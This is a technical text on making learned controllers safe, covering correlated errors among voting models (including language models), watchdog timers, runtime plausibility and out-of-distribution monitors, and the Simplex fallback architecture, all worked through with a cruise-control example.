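Much of this improvement came from having good versions rather than different ones. Since 27 of the 48 programs never failed, any set containing at least two of them could not fail, whatever the third program did. These sets made up 10,296 of the 11,844 that never failed. Of the other 7,000 sets, which contained at least two faulty programs, only 22 per cent avoided every failure. The averages also depend heavily on one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the average version would have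 failed on about 173 inputs, not far above the 131 for voting. Voting is good at removing the effect of a single bad program, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which program is bad.

Most of the joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. Part of the specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Such triangles are hard inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's sense. Changing the agent system gave little protection. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

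*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, with 12 models writing solutions to 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among three solutions achieved 0.43 of the gain that would have been possible if the solutions had failed independently, and voting among five achieved 0.44. When one model wrote all the solutions, these figures fell to 0.27 and 0.24. Using different programming languages helped a little, and using different prompts hardly helped at all. The best pair of models solved 97 per cent of problems by voting, while the stronger of the two solved 98 per cent alone.

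Both 2026 studies concern programs that models wrote, not the outputs of a model acting as a controller. Engineers can read and test such a program, and sometimes prove it correct. The results apply directly to a team that uses agents to write three versions of a braking rule, but are only indirect evidence about three neural networks that each compute an acceleration.

### Coverage and certainty

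For running models, two simple measures show how much a vote could possibly achieve. Coverage is the share of cases in which at least one model is right, and certainty is the share in which all of them are right. If E₁, E₂ and so on are the sets of cases that each model gets wrong, and S is the set of all cases, then

coverage = 1 − (cases in every E) / (cases in S)

certainty = 1 − (cases in at least one E) / (cases in S)

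Suppose three obstacle detectors, A, B and C, each examine 1,000 recorded scenes that contain a stopped vehicle.

| Detectors that miss the vehicle | Scenes |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 5 |
| A and B | 4 |
| A and C | 4 |
| B and C | 12 |
| A alone | 7 |
| B alone | 9 |
| C alone | 19 |
| None | 940 |

Coverage, 99.5 per cent, is the upper limit for any voting rule, because no model is correct in the other five scenes. Certainty, 94 per cent, is the lower limit for any sensible rule, because such a rule will not overturn a unanimous correct answer. A two-out-of-three vote misses 25 vehicles, five more than A misses when used alone. The upper limit applies only to rules that select one of the models' answers. If one model estimates a distance as 45 m and another as 55 m, their average may be exactly right although both are wrong.

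Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured both quantities for each object in a driving simulator. They started with one model and one camera, which had a coverage and certainty of 0.806. They then added either four more cameras for the same model or four different models for the same camera.

| System | Coverage | Certainty | Score with a vote |
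|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one camera | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 |
| One model, five cameras | 0.903 | 0.687 | 0.374 |
| Four models, one camera | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.609 |
| Five models, one camera | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.559 |

The score is mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The vote kept any object that at least half of the detectors found. Different models raised coverage more than different cameras did, but the test was hard for the cameras because they were all of the same type, stood at most 60 cm from the centre, and had to match the objects in the centre camera's view. The experiment does not show how much a different kind of sensor, such as radar, would add.

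The best of these votes improved only slightly on the best single model, which scored 0.588. High coverage also did not guarantee a good result. The pair with the highest coverage scored 0.551 when the system accepted every detection from either model, which was lower than the 0.570 one of them scored alone. Coverage rises whenever a new model is right about something the others miss, even if it also produces many false detections.

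Nagao and Machida suggest picking a third model that has low certainty when paired with each of the two existing ones, because its correct detections then differ from theirs. This is reasonable for models of similar quality. But an inaccurate model also has low certainty with every other model, so the engineer should set a minimum accuracy first.

### Errors that many models share

The largest measurements of shared errors come from language models, because researchers can ask dozens or hundreds of them the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. This agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between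 more accurate models. Improving two models may therefore make them worse at catching each other's remaining errors.

Shared errors can make even a large vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on legal questions. The majority was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote had no way to identify which one.

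Redundancy can cover only the cases that at least one model gets right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems. A smaller group of 18 all failed on the same 7.9 per cent of hard programming problems. On science questions, the figure was 12.7 per cent when models had to write their own answers, but zero when the same test was multiple choice. With many models, at least one is likely to guess correctly from a short list. A controller that outputs an acceleration has no such list, so the higher figures are probably the better guide, although they are imprecise because they rest on only 5 to 17 questions each.

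The only reliable way to find this ceiling is to count how often the whole group fails together, because the rates at which pairs fail together don't determine it. Suppose three models each fail on 20 scenes, and every pair fails together on 10. If all three fail on the same 10 scenes, a majority vote fails on 10. If each pair shares a different 10, the three never all fail together, but the majority vote fails on 30. Chen found that even a statistical model fitted to every pair of the 67 language models predicted that all would fail on 2.3 per cent of the mathematics problems, less than half the true figure.

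Asking one model repeatedly adds very little. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent votes that N correlated votes are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between errors. With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and adding more attempts can never raise that number above 3.3. Telling the same model to use a different strategy for each attempt did not solve the problem. Li and Hai (2026) found in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that repeated answers from one model were close to copies, and that a vote among three of them barely reduced losses.

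### Choosing differences that matter

Different random starting weights or prompts are easy ways to make models look different, but they leave the main causes of shared errors in place. Three cruise networks trained from different starting weights would all imitate the same model predictive controller on the same simulated car, and would probably learn the same errors from both. Differences in sensors, training data, architecture and task are more useful.

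| Difference | Example for a cruise controller | Errors it may separate | Errors that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Radar for one model, a camera for the other | Radar echoes, camera glare | Heavy spray that affects both |
| Training data | Recordings from separate fleets | Gaps in one data set | Situations that are rare everywhere |
| Architecture | Two unrelated network designs | Weaknesses of one design | Inputs that are hard for any design |
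| Task | One model commands acceleration, the other predicts whether the gap will become too short | Flaws in the controller that the first model imitates | A wrong rule for the safe gap |

Giving the second model a different task is often the most valuable of these options because that model can be much simpler than the first. In the extreme case, the second channel is a conventional fallback controller with no learned parts.

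*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that groups of language models selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than other groups of similar ability on all ten benchmarks. The reduction was usually small, such as 0.9 per 100 questions on one benchmark. The largest was 4.3 per 100, on a very hard test where the diverse groups also failed to reach a majority on 5.5 more questions per 100. Failing to reach a majority is much better than agreeing on a wrong command, but only if the controller has a safe response to disagreement.

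### Measuring joint failures on hard cases

The development team should assemble difficult scenes, such as late cut-ins, heavy spray or a lorry partly in the lane, and run every model on all of them. If two models fail on F₁ and F₂ of T scenes, independence predicts

F₁ × F₂ / T

joint failures. With 2,000 scenes, 40 failures for one model and 50 for the other, that is one joint failure. If both fail on 15, they share a weakness, and the 15 scenes may show what it is.

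Easy scenes should not dominate the test. Nogueira and colleagues found significant correlation in 66 per cent of pairs of solutions on ordinary inputs and in 72 per cent on extreme ones. The test team then weights each type of scene by how often it occurs in real driving to estimate the joint failure rate on the road. If the test finds no joint failures in 2,000 scenes, the rule of three still applies, and the result shows only that both models fail on fewer than about one such scene in 670.

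The team should also look for shared causes behind failures that look different. In one contest problem, Nogueira and colleagues found 16 different patterns of failed tests among 34 faulty solutions, most of which came from the same mistaken approach. Two cruise networks might likewise fail in different scenes because both misjudge the speed of a partly hidden car, and a slightly different scene could cause both to fail.

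### Picking the voting rule

A voting system can brake when any detector reports an obstacle, when at least two do, or only when all three do. The best rule depends on how harmful a missed obstacle is compared with a false alarm, which can cause a rear-end collision. For detectors A, B and C, suppose a million scenes of ordinary driving include 1,000 with a stopped vehicle. The miss counts follow from the earlier table, and the false alarm counts are invented.

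| Brake when | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs as much as 5 false alarms | Total cost if a miss costs as much as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any detector reports | 5 | 300 | 325 | 800 |
| Two report | 25 | 60 | 185 | 2,560 |
| All three report | 60 | 10 | 310 | 6,010 |

Braking on any report becomes the best choice once a miss is more than 12 times as bad as a false alarm. An engineer who assumed that misses were independent would multiply the individual miss rates and predict only 2.6 misses for the two-report rule, instead of 25. With the same false alarms, that rule would then seem best until a miss was about 95 times as bad as a false alarm. The engineer would therefore choose the wrong rule whenever a miss was between 12 and about 95 times as bad.

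Li and Hai tested this approach with 28 language models on four tasks in which a model had to accept or reject items such as factual claims or programs. Choosing the rule by expected loss, while assuming independent errors, reduced the average loss by 13 per cent compared with a plain majority vote. Using the measured correlations between errors as well raised the reduction to 16 per cent and changed the chosen rule in 41 per cent of cases. Most of the benefit therefore came from taking losses into account, which requires no new model.

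These measurements are valid only until either model changes. Retraining can make two models fail more alike, for example if the team adds the same incident recordings to both data sets. The gains that Littlewood and colleagues calculated both rose and fell as the versions improved, so each new release needs a new count of joint failures on scenes that neither model has trained on.

### A second model or a better one

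The same budget could instead pay for improving the best model. Adding two models and taking a majority vote is worthwhile only if there are more cases where only the best model is wrong than cases where only the best model is right. In the detector example, the vote corrects 7 of A's misses but introduces 12 new ones, so A is better alone.

A vote among models often does worse than the best model alone when the models differ in quality. Chen tested all 455 sets of three from 15 language models, and on a hard benchmark the vote scored on average 10 percentage points below the best member. When the models were of similar quality, a vote among different models beat repeated attempts by the best one by about 2.7 points. A developer with one strong model and two weak ones should therefore improve the strong one or replace the weak ones before building a voter.

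A second model can be more useful as a check than as a voter. If the car brakes when either A or B reports an obstacle, it misses only the nine vehicles that both overlook, compared with 20 for A alone. To match that by improving A, the developer would have to remove more than half of its misses. B can be worse than A overall, but it must detect vehicles that A misses without raising too many false alarms. The arrangement also needs a safe response when the models disagree. Gentle braking is usually safe on a motorway, but a controller that must choose between steering left and right may have no safe option.

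## Watchdog timers and monitors for wrong but timely outputs

One model can check another only while the computers running them keep producing outputs. Watchdog timers detect a computer that stops or falls behind, and runtime monitors check for wrong commands that arrive on time.

### The countdown circuit

A watchdog timer is a counter that starts at a preset value and counts down at a fixed rate. The computer has to send it a signal, called a kick, before the count reaches zero, and each kick restarts the count. Suppose the counter starts at 120 and drops by one every millisecond. A healthy program that kicks every 100 ms keeps the count at 20 or above. If the program hangs, the count reaches zero 120 ms after the last kick, and the watchdog resets the computer or disconnects it from the actuator.

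A watchdog circuit should share as little as possible with the computer it monitors. In *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, Ganssle advises against relying on the watchdogs built into processor chips. Most of them use the processor's own clock, which can fail, and a program running out of control may change their settings.

He also describes the failure of Clementine, a spacecraft that mapped the Moon in 1994. Its computer apparently locked up with one or more thrusters firing. The designers had set a time limit for the thrusters in software, which hung with everything else, and nobody had used the processor's hardware watchdog. Controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect. By the time a hardware reset worked, the fuel was nearly gone and the spacecraft could not continue to the asteroid it was meant to visit.

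A watchdog must also keep the faulty computer from regaining control. Ganssle was present when the software of an industrial thickness gauge crashed. The watchdog closed a lead shutter over the radioactive source, but the crashed program was still running and reopened it. In a car, the relay that disconnects a failed computer should therefore stay open until the computer has restarted and passed a self-test.

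### Windows, sequences and questions

A program can get stuck in a short loop that contains the kick, so it kicks far too often and a simple watchdog never times out. A windowed watchdog also treats an early kick as a fault. For a program that should kick every 100 ms, it might accept kicks only between 80 and 120 ms after the previous one.

Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits* describes two further refinements. In a sequence check, each part of the program leaves a marker when it runs, and the program kicks the watchdog only if all the markers are present and in order. In a question-and-answer watchdog, the circuit supplies a number, and the processor must perform a predefined calculation on it and return the result within the time window. IEC 61508 limits how much fault detection a designer may claim for the first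 three types.

| Watchdog | Fault it can detect | Highest claim under IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The program stops or runs late | Low |
| Windowed | The program also runs too fast | Medium |
| Windowed with sequence check | The program also skips or reorders steps | High |
| Question and answer | The processor also calculates wrongly | Not listed separately |

*Q&A Watchdog Overview and Configuration* (Schott, 2021) describes a Texas Instruments chip that requires four answers to each question, three in the first half of the cycle and one in the second. A failed cycle adds one to an error counter, a good cycle subtracts one, and the chip acts when the count exceeds a threshold. This tolerates an occasional glitch, but a computer that failed every second cycle would keep the count at 0 or 1 and never exceed a threshold of 1.

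### Which program sends the kick

A watchdog kicked from a timer interrupt, a short routine that the hardware runs at fixed intervals, usually does not trip when the main program hangs, because the interrupt keeps running. Programmers are often tempted to use this design. *Top two mistakes with watchdog timers* (2010) gives the example of a 250 ms watchdog kicked by an interrupt every 200 ms.

*Proper watchdog timer use* (2014) recommends that each task report when it finishes, and that the program kick the watchdog only when all of them have reported. Monitoring only the lowest-priority task is not enough, because if a higher-priority task stops running, the lowest-priority one gets more processor time and runs better.

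For the cruise controller, the tasks are reading the radar, running the network and sending the command to the throttle. The program could still pass this check if the network hung and the sending task kept resending an old command. To prevent this, each command can carry the number of the radar reading it came from, and the sending task reports only if that number has increased.

### The Mars Pathfinder resets

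A few days after NASA's Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997, its computer began resetting itself (Jones, 1997, *Mars Rover Experience with Threads*). *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997) gives the account of the engineer who led the software team.

The computer exchanged data with its instruments in 125 ms cycles. One task set up the transfers for the next cycle, and another distributed the data that had arrived. Before setting up a new cycle, the first task checked that the second had finished. If it hadn't, the spacecraft reset the computer. This software check did the same job as a countdown circuit.

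The distribution task ran late because of a fault called priority inversion:

1. The weather instrument's task, which had low priority, locked a shared resource for what should have been a moment.
2. Several medium-priority tasks interrupted it before it could release the lock.
3. The high-priority distribution task needed the same resource and had to wait.
4. The medium-priority tasks kept running, so the weather task could not finish, and the distribution task missed its deadline.

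The engineers fixed this by turning on priority inheritance, a setting that raises a task holding a lock to the priority of the most important task waiting for that lock. The weather task then finished quickly and released the lock.

A watchdog kicked by a timer interrupt would have missed this fault, because the processor was busy and working normally throughout. The check caught it by testing whether one particular task had finished. But a reset can't remove a design fault, so the problem recurred when the same workload returned. Each reset kept the data already collected and postponed the rest of that day's activities to the next day.

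The team had seen the problem before landing but couldn't reproduce it. They had tested with the highest data rates they expected, but the real rates were higher. After the resets on Mars, they repeated the activities in the laboratory with a tool that recorded what each task was doing. Reeves reports in *Priority Inversion* that they reproduced and diagnosed the fault in less than 18 hours. Engineers should therefore record and investigate every watchdog trip, even if the restart went well.

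### Setting the timeout for the cruise controller

A car on a motorway, unlike a lander sitting on Mars, can't wait for its computer to restart. In ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, the time available is called the fault tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) describes it as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The system must both detect the fault and react to it within that interval.

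Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s with the required gap of 52 m. The lead car brakes to a stop, and the cruise computer hangs at the same moment, leaving the throttle at its last setting. A fallback controller then brakes as hard as the lead car did, but d seconds later. Both cars need the same braking distance, so

final gap = 52 m − 30 m/s × d

The fallback must have the brakes working within 1.4 s for the car to stop with 10 m to spare. The network sends a command every 100 ms, so a watchdog that waits for three missed cycles takes 300 ms to trip, during which the car travels 9 m without control. The switching and braking times below are illustrative.

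| Step | Three missed cycles | Tight timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog runs out | 300 ms | 120 ms |
| Relay switches to the fallback | 30 ms | 30 ms |
| Brakes build up pressure | 250 ms | 250 ms |
| Total | 580 ms | 400 ms |
| Distance at 30 m/s | 17.4 m | 12 m |

Either timeout is fast enough here. But if the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² and the fallback at only 5 m/s², the follower needs 34 m more than the lead car to stop. The final gap is about 1 m with the slower watchdog and 6 m with the faster one. The result depends heavily on which emergency the engineer assumes. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* criticises current practice for judging the start of a hazardous event subjectively.

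The timeout should be only slightly longer than the task's normal period, though a very tight timeout trips on ordinary delays. The cruise network does the same arithmetic in every cycle, so its running time hardly varies and a timeout of 120 ms is realistic. A large model that shares a graphics processor with other programs may need a longer timeout, based on the slowest runs that engineers measure under full load.

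Restarting the computer can take tens of seconds, so the watchdog should disconnect it and start the fallback before triggering the reset.

### Wrong commands that arrive on time

If the cruise network commands the car to accelerate behind a braking vehicle, all tasks still finish in order and on time, and the processor still answers the watchdog's questions correctly.

An engineer could make the watchdog's test more demanding by feeding the network a stored input and comparing its command with the one it gave when new. This would detect many kinds of damage to the stored weights, but not a learned error, because the undamaged network makes the same error.

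*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) treats late outputs and implausible outputs from driving perception as separate hazards. It sets a goal of meeting deadlines for late outputs and of checking the content for implausible ones.

### Range and consistency checks on the inputs

The simplest content checks compare sensor readings with fixed limits and with each other. For the cruise controller, the distance must lie within the radar's range and change at about the rate that the relative speed implies. If the follower is closing at 5 m/s, the distance should fall by 0.5 m per cycle. A reading that stays identical to the last digit for one second has probably frozen. A camera can provide a second estimate of the distance.

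These checks are easy to understand and test, and they catch many sensor faults. But a sudden 20 m drop in measured distance could be a radar error or another car cutting in, and each requires a different safe response. The checks also miss errors that affect both sensors in the same way, and all network errors made on correct readings. In the experiment by Tran and colleagues, the network failed at ordinary speeds and distances that any range check would accept.

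A range check can also cover the operating domain. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested such a check on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their monitor rejected an image if the aircraft's position or attitude was outside set limits, such as a distance of 3 nautical miles or a roll of 10 degrees. The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the 2,212 test images, under a strict standard for locating the runway. Of all the test images, the monitor rejected 4.6 per cent on which the network was wrong and 15.9 per cent on which it was right.

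### Why an unfamiliar input is not an error

An out-of-distribution detector measures how much an input differs from the training data. Dario and colleagues used a deliberately simple one that computes four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, edge content and entropy (how varied the pixels are). It rejects the image if any of these values is more extreme than in nearly all the training images. More elaborate detectors use a second network trained to reconstruct normal images, and raise an alarm when it reconstructs an input poorly.

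Dario and colleagues also tested a monitor that checks the values in the runway network's last layer. It stores the ranges of these values during correct detections and rejects a new detection whose values fall outside them. One can calculate from their results how often the network was wrong on the images each monitor rejected and on those it accepted.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Network wrong on rejected images | Network wrong on accepted images |
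|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 20.5% | 22% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar image | 19.1% | 21% | 20% |
| Network's internal values | 10.6% | 38% | 18% |
| All three together | 40.8% | 24% | 18% |

The images that looked unfamiliar were hardly more likely to cause an error than the others. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors complement each other and together remove about half the errors (48 per cent). However, the monitors rejected 41 per cent of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have removed 41 per cent of the errors. Only the monitor of internal values did much better than chance.

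When the researchers added slight random noise to the images, the detector of unfamiliar images rejected 99.8 per cent of them, as its designers intended, including every one that caused an error. But the network was still right on 68 per cent of the noisy images, so an aircraft using this monitor would have lost a mostly working system. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39 per cent of images, and the detector caught fewer than a sixth of those errors.

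These results arise because a network can handle some inputs unlike its training data and fail on others that closely resemble it. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) therefore argue for judging monitors by how many wrong predictions they catch rather than how well they recognise unfamiliar data. An out-of-distribution detector is still a useful precaution, since nobody has tested the network on unfamiliar inputs, but it can't certify that a familiar input is safe.

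### Uncertainty estimates

Many networks that classify objects also output a confidence score. The simplest uncertainty monitor rejects outputs with low scores, but Ferreira and colleagues warn that a network can be wrong with high confidence. The cruise network outputs an acceleration without a confidence score, so a monitor has to estimate its uncertainty another way.

One method of detecting wrong outputs trains several networks and measures how much their outputs differ, but it misses errors that all the networks share. A method that needs less computation runs a single network several times with random neurons switched off. Conformal prediction uses measured errors. Suppose a camera estimates the distance in 999 recorded scenes where the true distance is known. The engineer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and finds that the 950th is 4 m. If new scenes come from the same conditions,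 the true distance will lie within 4 m of the estimate at least 95 per cent of the time.

That guarantee is an average over all scenes. If one scene in ten is wet, the margin could hold in every dry scene but only half of the wet ones, and still hold in 95 per cent of scenes overall. The guarantee also no longer applies if conditions change, which is when a warning would be most useful.

A number that looks like a probability needs testing before anyone uses it as one. *ProbGuard*, a monitor first described in 2025, estimates the chance that a system will stay safe and intervenes when the estimate drops below a threshold. *ProbGuard* (2025) reports false alarms in none of the safe runs with a threshold of 0.3, 75 per cent of them with 0.5, and all of them with 0.7, so the estimated chance of staying safe fell below 70 per cent at some point in every safe run. In driving tests, each check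 took about 100 ms, a full cycle of the cruise controller.

### Physical plausibility

Plausibility checks compare an output with what is physically possible or sensible. Pavlitska and colleagues give two examples of implausible outputs, detected pedestrians floating in mid-air and detected cars with unrealistic shapes. For the cruise controller, a check could reject any command to accelerate while the gap is shrinking and already close to the minimum. A more thorough check predicts where the car could go next. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues did this in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, where a model racing car switched to a safety controller if any predicted position touched an obstacle.

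Two common rules concern the surrounding traffic. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a car that is 60 m behind another and closing at 5 m/s has 12 s. Responsibility-sensitive safety uses assumptions about how hard each car can brake and how fast it can react to calculate a minimum distance.

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) compared both rules with two learned monitors, using Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. SelfOracle flags camera images that it reconstructs badly. FusionMonitor, which Cheng and colleagues developed, is a small network trained to predict collisions from the driving software's internal signals over the last ten frames. The researchers adjusted every monitor to raise alarms on about 5 per cent, and then 1 per cent, of safe frames. The table gives the percentage of frames that raised an alarm in the last three seconds before a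 collision.

| Monitor | Highway, 5% false alarms | Highway, 1% | Junction, 5% | Junction, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 23 | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| Responsibility-sensitive safety | 32 | 11 | 27 | 10 |
| SelfOracle | 31 | 8 | 53 | 24 |
| FusionMonitor | 47 | 18 | 76 | 54 |

The physical rules did poorly partly because the highway scenario involved cars cutting in. Until a car starts to change lanes, a rule based on distance and speed may not distinguish a safe scene from a dangerous one. The rules also used distances and speeds from Apollo's perception software, so they were affected by its errors. A plausibility check on a command has the same weakness, because it can accept a command to accelerate when the radar has missed a car.

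### Checks over time

Some errors are visible only across several frames. A detected pedestrian may vanish for a tenth of a second and reappear, or an acceleration command may jump between 1 and −2 m/s². A monitor can compare successive outputs and flag such changes. It will miss an error that stays the same, such as a stopped lorry that the perception software fails to detect in every frame.

Designers also filter alarms by acting only after several in a row. Cheng and colleagues measured how this affected the share of highway collisions flagged at the 5 per cent setting. Requiring ten alarms in a row instead of one reduced that share from 97 to 12 per cent for SelfOracle and from 81 to 35 per cent for FusionMonitor.

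SelfOracle's 97 per cent is less impressive than it looks. Their data contain about 59 frames in the three seconds before each collision. A device that raised alarms at random on 5 per cent of frames would raise at least one during those 59 frames with probability

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

Chance would therefore account for most of the apparent detections. Requiring several alarms in a row gives a fairer comparison. With the 1 per cent setting and three alarms in a row required, FusionMonitor caught 33 per cent of highway collisions and 83 per cent of junction collisions.

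An alarm must also come early enough to prevent a crash. With that setting, FusionMonitor's successful warnings came an average of about two seconds before impact. Full braking at 8 m/s² for two seconds leaves a car 16 m behind where it would otherwise have been, enough to avoid some collisions but not all.

The best way to test an alarm is to act on it and see what happens. *Dual Stress* (2026) reran 85 simulated collisions with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and the vehicle avoided 82 of them. The study had not yet compared this with braking at times when no alarm had sounded, so some of the benefit may come from braking itself rather than from the alarm's timing.

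### The false-alarm problem

A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 1 per cent of its checks on safe driving raise an alarm, that is

36,000 × 0.01 = 360 false alarms an hour

Requiring three in a row seems to solve the problem. If the checks were independent, the rate would be

36,000 × 0.01³ = 0.036 an hour

or about one every 28 hours. But consecutive frames are a tenth of a second apart and show almost the same scene. Whatever caused the first false alarm, such as a shadow under a bridge, is usually still there in the next frame.

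Suppose that after one false alarm, the next check has an 80 per cent chance of giving another. The 360 false alarms then come in bursts averaging five each, or 72 bursts an hour. Of these, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent last at least three checks, causing 46 false interventions an hour, over 1,000 times the figure for independent checks. The filter also delays real alarms by 0.2 s, or 6 m at 30 m/s. Engineers should therefore count bursts in long recordings of normal driving rather than multiply the single-frame rate.

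A monitor's false alarms can do more harm than the errors it is meant to catch. Suppose each false alarm triggers hard braking, and one such stop in 100,000 causes a crash. Even 0.036 false alarms an hour would then cause 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ crashes an hour, five times the rate the earlier fault tree allowed for all wrong commands from the network. At 46 false alarms an hour, there would be a crash about every 2,200 hours.

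It helps to match the response to the strength of the evidence. After a single alarm, the car could ease off the throttle, which does little harm if the alarm is false. It would brake hard only if the alarms continued or a second kind of monitor also raised one. This works for a cruise controller because a slightly larger gap is nearly always safe, but a landing aircraft that loses its view of the runway has no such mild option.

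### Evidence for the monitor itself

A learned monitor is itself a trained network, so it can have design faults too. FusionMonitor has about 35,000 parameters, nearly 20 times as many as the cruise network. Its results also varied by chance between training runs, so an assessor has to test the particular copy that goes into the car. When Cheng and colleagues trained it three times, it caught an average of 17.6 per cent of dangerous frames on the highway at the 1 per cent setting, with a standard deviation of 9.0.

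Small tests leave wide uncertainty about a monitor's error rates. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a monitor raised no false alarms in 100 normal driving scenarios and caught 29 of 31 failures. The paper calculates, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true false-alarm rate is at most 3.6 per cent per scenario, and calls this strong evidence of reliability. But if each scenario lasted a minute, a rate of 3.6 per cent would mean about two false alarms an hour. A similar calculation shows that the monitor could be missing up to 19 per cent of failures.

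The failure target determines how much evidence the monitor needs. Suppose the cruise network gives a dangerous command once in 100,000 hours, and the target is 7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The monitor may miss at most 0.7 per cent of those commands. By the rule of three, showing this requires testing the monitor on about 430 dangerous commands, and it must catch every one in time. The commands must also resemble the errors that occur in real use, but a developer who knew of 430 such errors would normally retrain the network to remove them.

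A more practical use of simulation is to search for the monitor's mistakes. Cheng and colleagues used an automated search to find scenes that their monitor misjudged, then retrained it on them. In highway collisions that the original monitor had missed, the retrained monitor caught 13.9 per cent of dangerous frames at the 1 per cent setting, up from 1.7 per cent, but still missed most of them.

Retraining the main network can also make its monitor out of date, because a detector that checks internal values against those of the old network has the wrong reference ranges for the new one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends treating the model, its detector and the safety argument as a set, so that all three can be updated when operating conditions change. Fixed limits on sensor readings and commands usually stay the same after such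 an update, which is a good reason to keep them even when a learned monitor catches more.

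## Letting a learned controller act only while a fallback can recover

In the Simplex architecture, a runtime monitor only has to check whether a fallback controller could still keep the system safe after the network's next command. Seto, Krogh and colleagues described the architecture in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely on a running system. The check is much simpler than deciding whether the command is right, which would require the monitor to model driving almost as well as the network does.

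### The parts of a Simplex system

A Simplex system has an unverified controller, which may be a neural network, and a fallback controller that engineers have verified. A monitor checks each command from the unverified controller, and a switch sends either that command or the fallback's to the actuator. For the cruise controller, the fallback can be a single rule that brakes the car at 6 m/s² until it stops. Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, but it is better than hitting the car in front.

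The monitor, switch and fallback are conventional programs that engineers can often keep small enough to prove correct, however large and opaque the network is. Zheng and colleagues propose the same arrangement for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models. Simplex would enforce, at run time, the limits that engineers have derived from tests and proofs.

### The recoverable set

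The monitor can't simply check that the next state is free of collisions. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The monitor instead needs the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as the largest set of states with two properties:

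- No state in the set is unsafe.
- If the system is in the set and the fallback acts for one step, the system is still in the set afterwards.

It is then enough to check one step ahead:

1. The system starts in the recoverable set.
2. At each step, the monitor predicts the state that the network's command would lead to. If that state is in the set, the switch passes the command on, and the system stays in the set.
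3. If the predicted state is outside the set, the fallback acts instead. The current state is in the set, so the fallback keeps the next one there too.
4. The system is therefore still in the set after every step, and since the set contains no unsafe state, the system never reaches one.

This proof holds however the network chooses its commands, but it assumes that the monitor has the correct current state, that its prediction covers everything that could happen in the next step, and that the fallback responds in time and behaves as modelled. Other road users can break the second assumption. If a car cuts in 15 m ahead, the cruise controller may leave the recoverable set even though it made no error, and the fallback can then only make a crash less likely or less severe.

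The monitor can make the prediction in several ways. Phan and colleagues suggest simulating one step if the system is fully predictable, or computing every state it could reach in that step if it is not. A cruder method is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the system can move in one step and switch to the fallback whenever the system leaves the smaller set.

### The gap a car needs

For the cruise controller, the recoverable set comes down to a minimum gap. Suppose the lead car brakes as hard as it can at the worst moment, just as the network commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². The follower keeps accelerating until the monitor has reacted and the brakes work. To avoid a collision it needs

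gap = distance covered during the delay + follower's stopping distance − leader's stopping distance

A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v stops in v²/(2a). With both cars at 30 m/s, the leader braking at 8 m/s² and the follower at 6 m/s², the sum is:

| | 0.2 s delay | 0.3 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered during the delay | 6.0 m | 9.1 m |
| Follower's speed when it starts braking | 30.4 m/s | 30.6 m/s |
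| Follower's stopping distance | 77.0 m | 78.0 m |
| Leader's stopping distance | 56.2 m | 56.2 m |
| Gap needed | 26.8 m | 30.9 m |

An extra tenth of a second adds about 4 m to the gap, 3 m from distance travelled and 1 m from the higher speed. The earlier watchdog example allowed 0.4 s for detection, switching and brake pressure, which would raise the gap to 35 m. Only the final positions matter in this calculation, because the follower brakes less hard than the leader, so the gap keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped.

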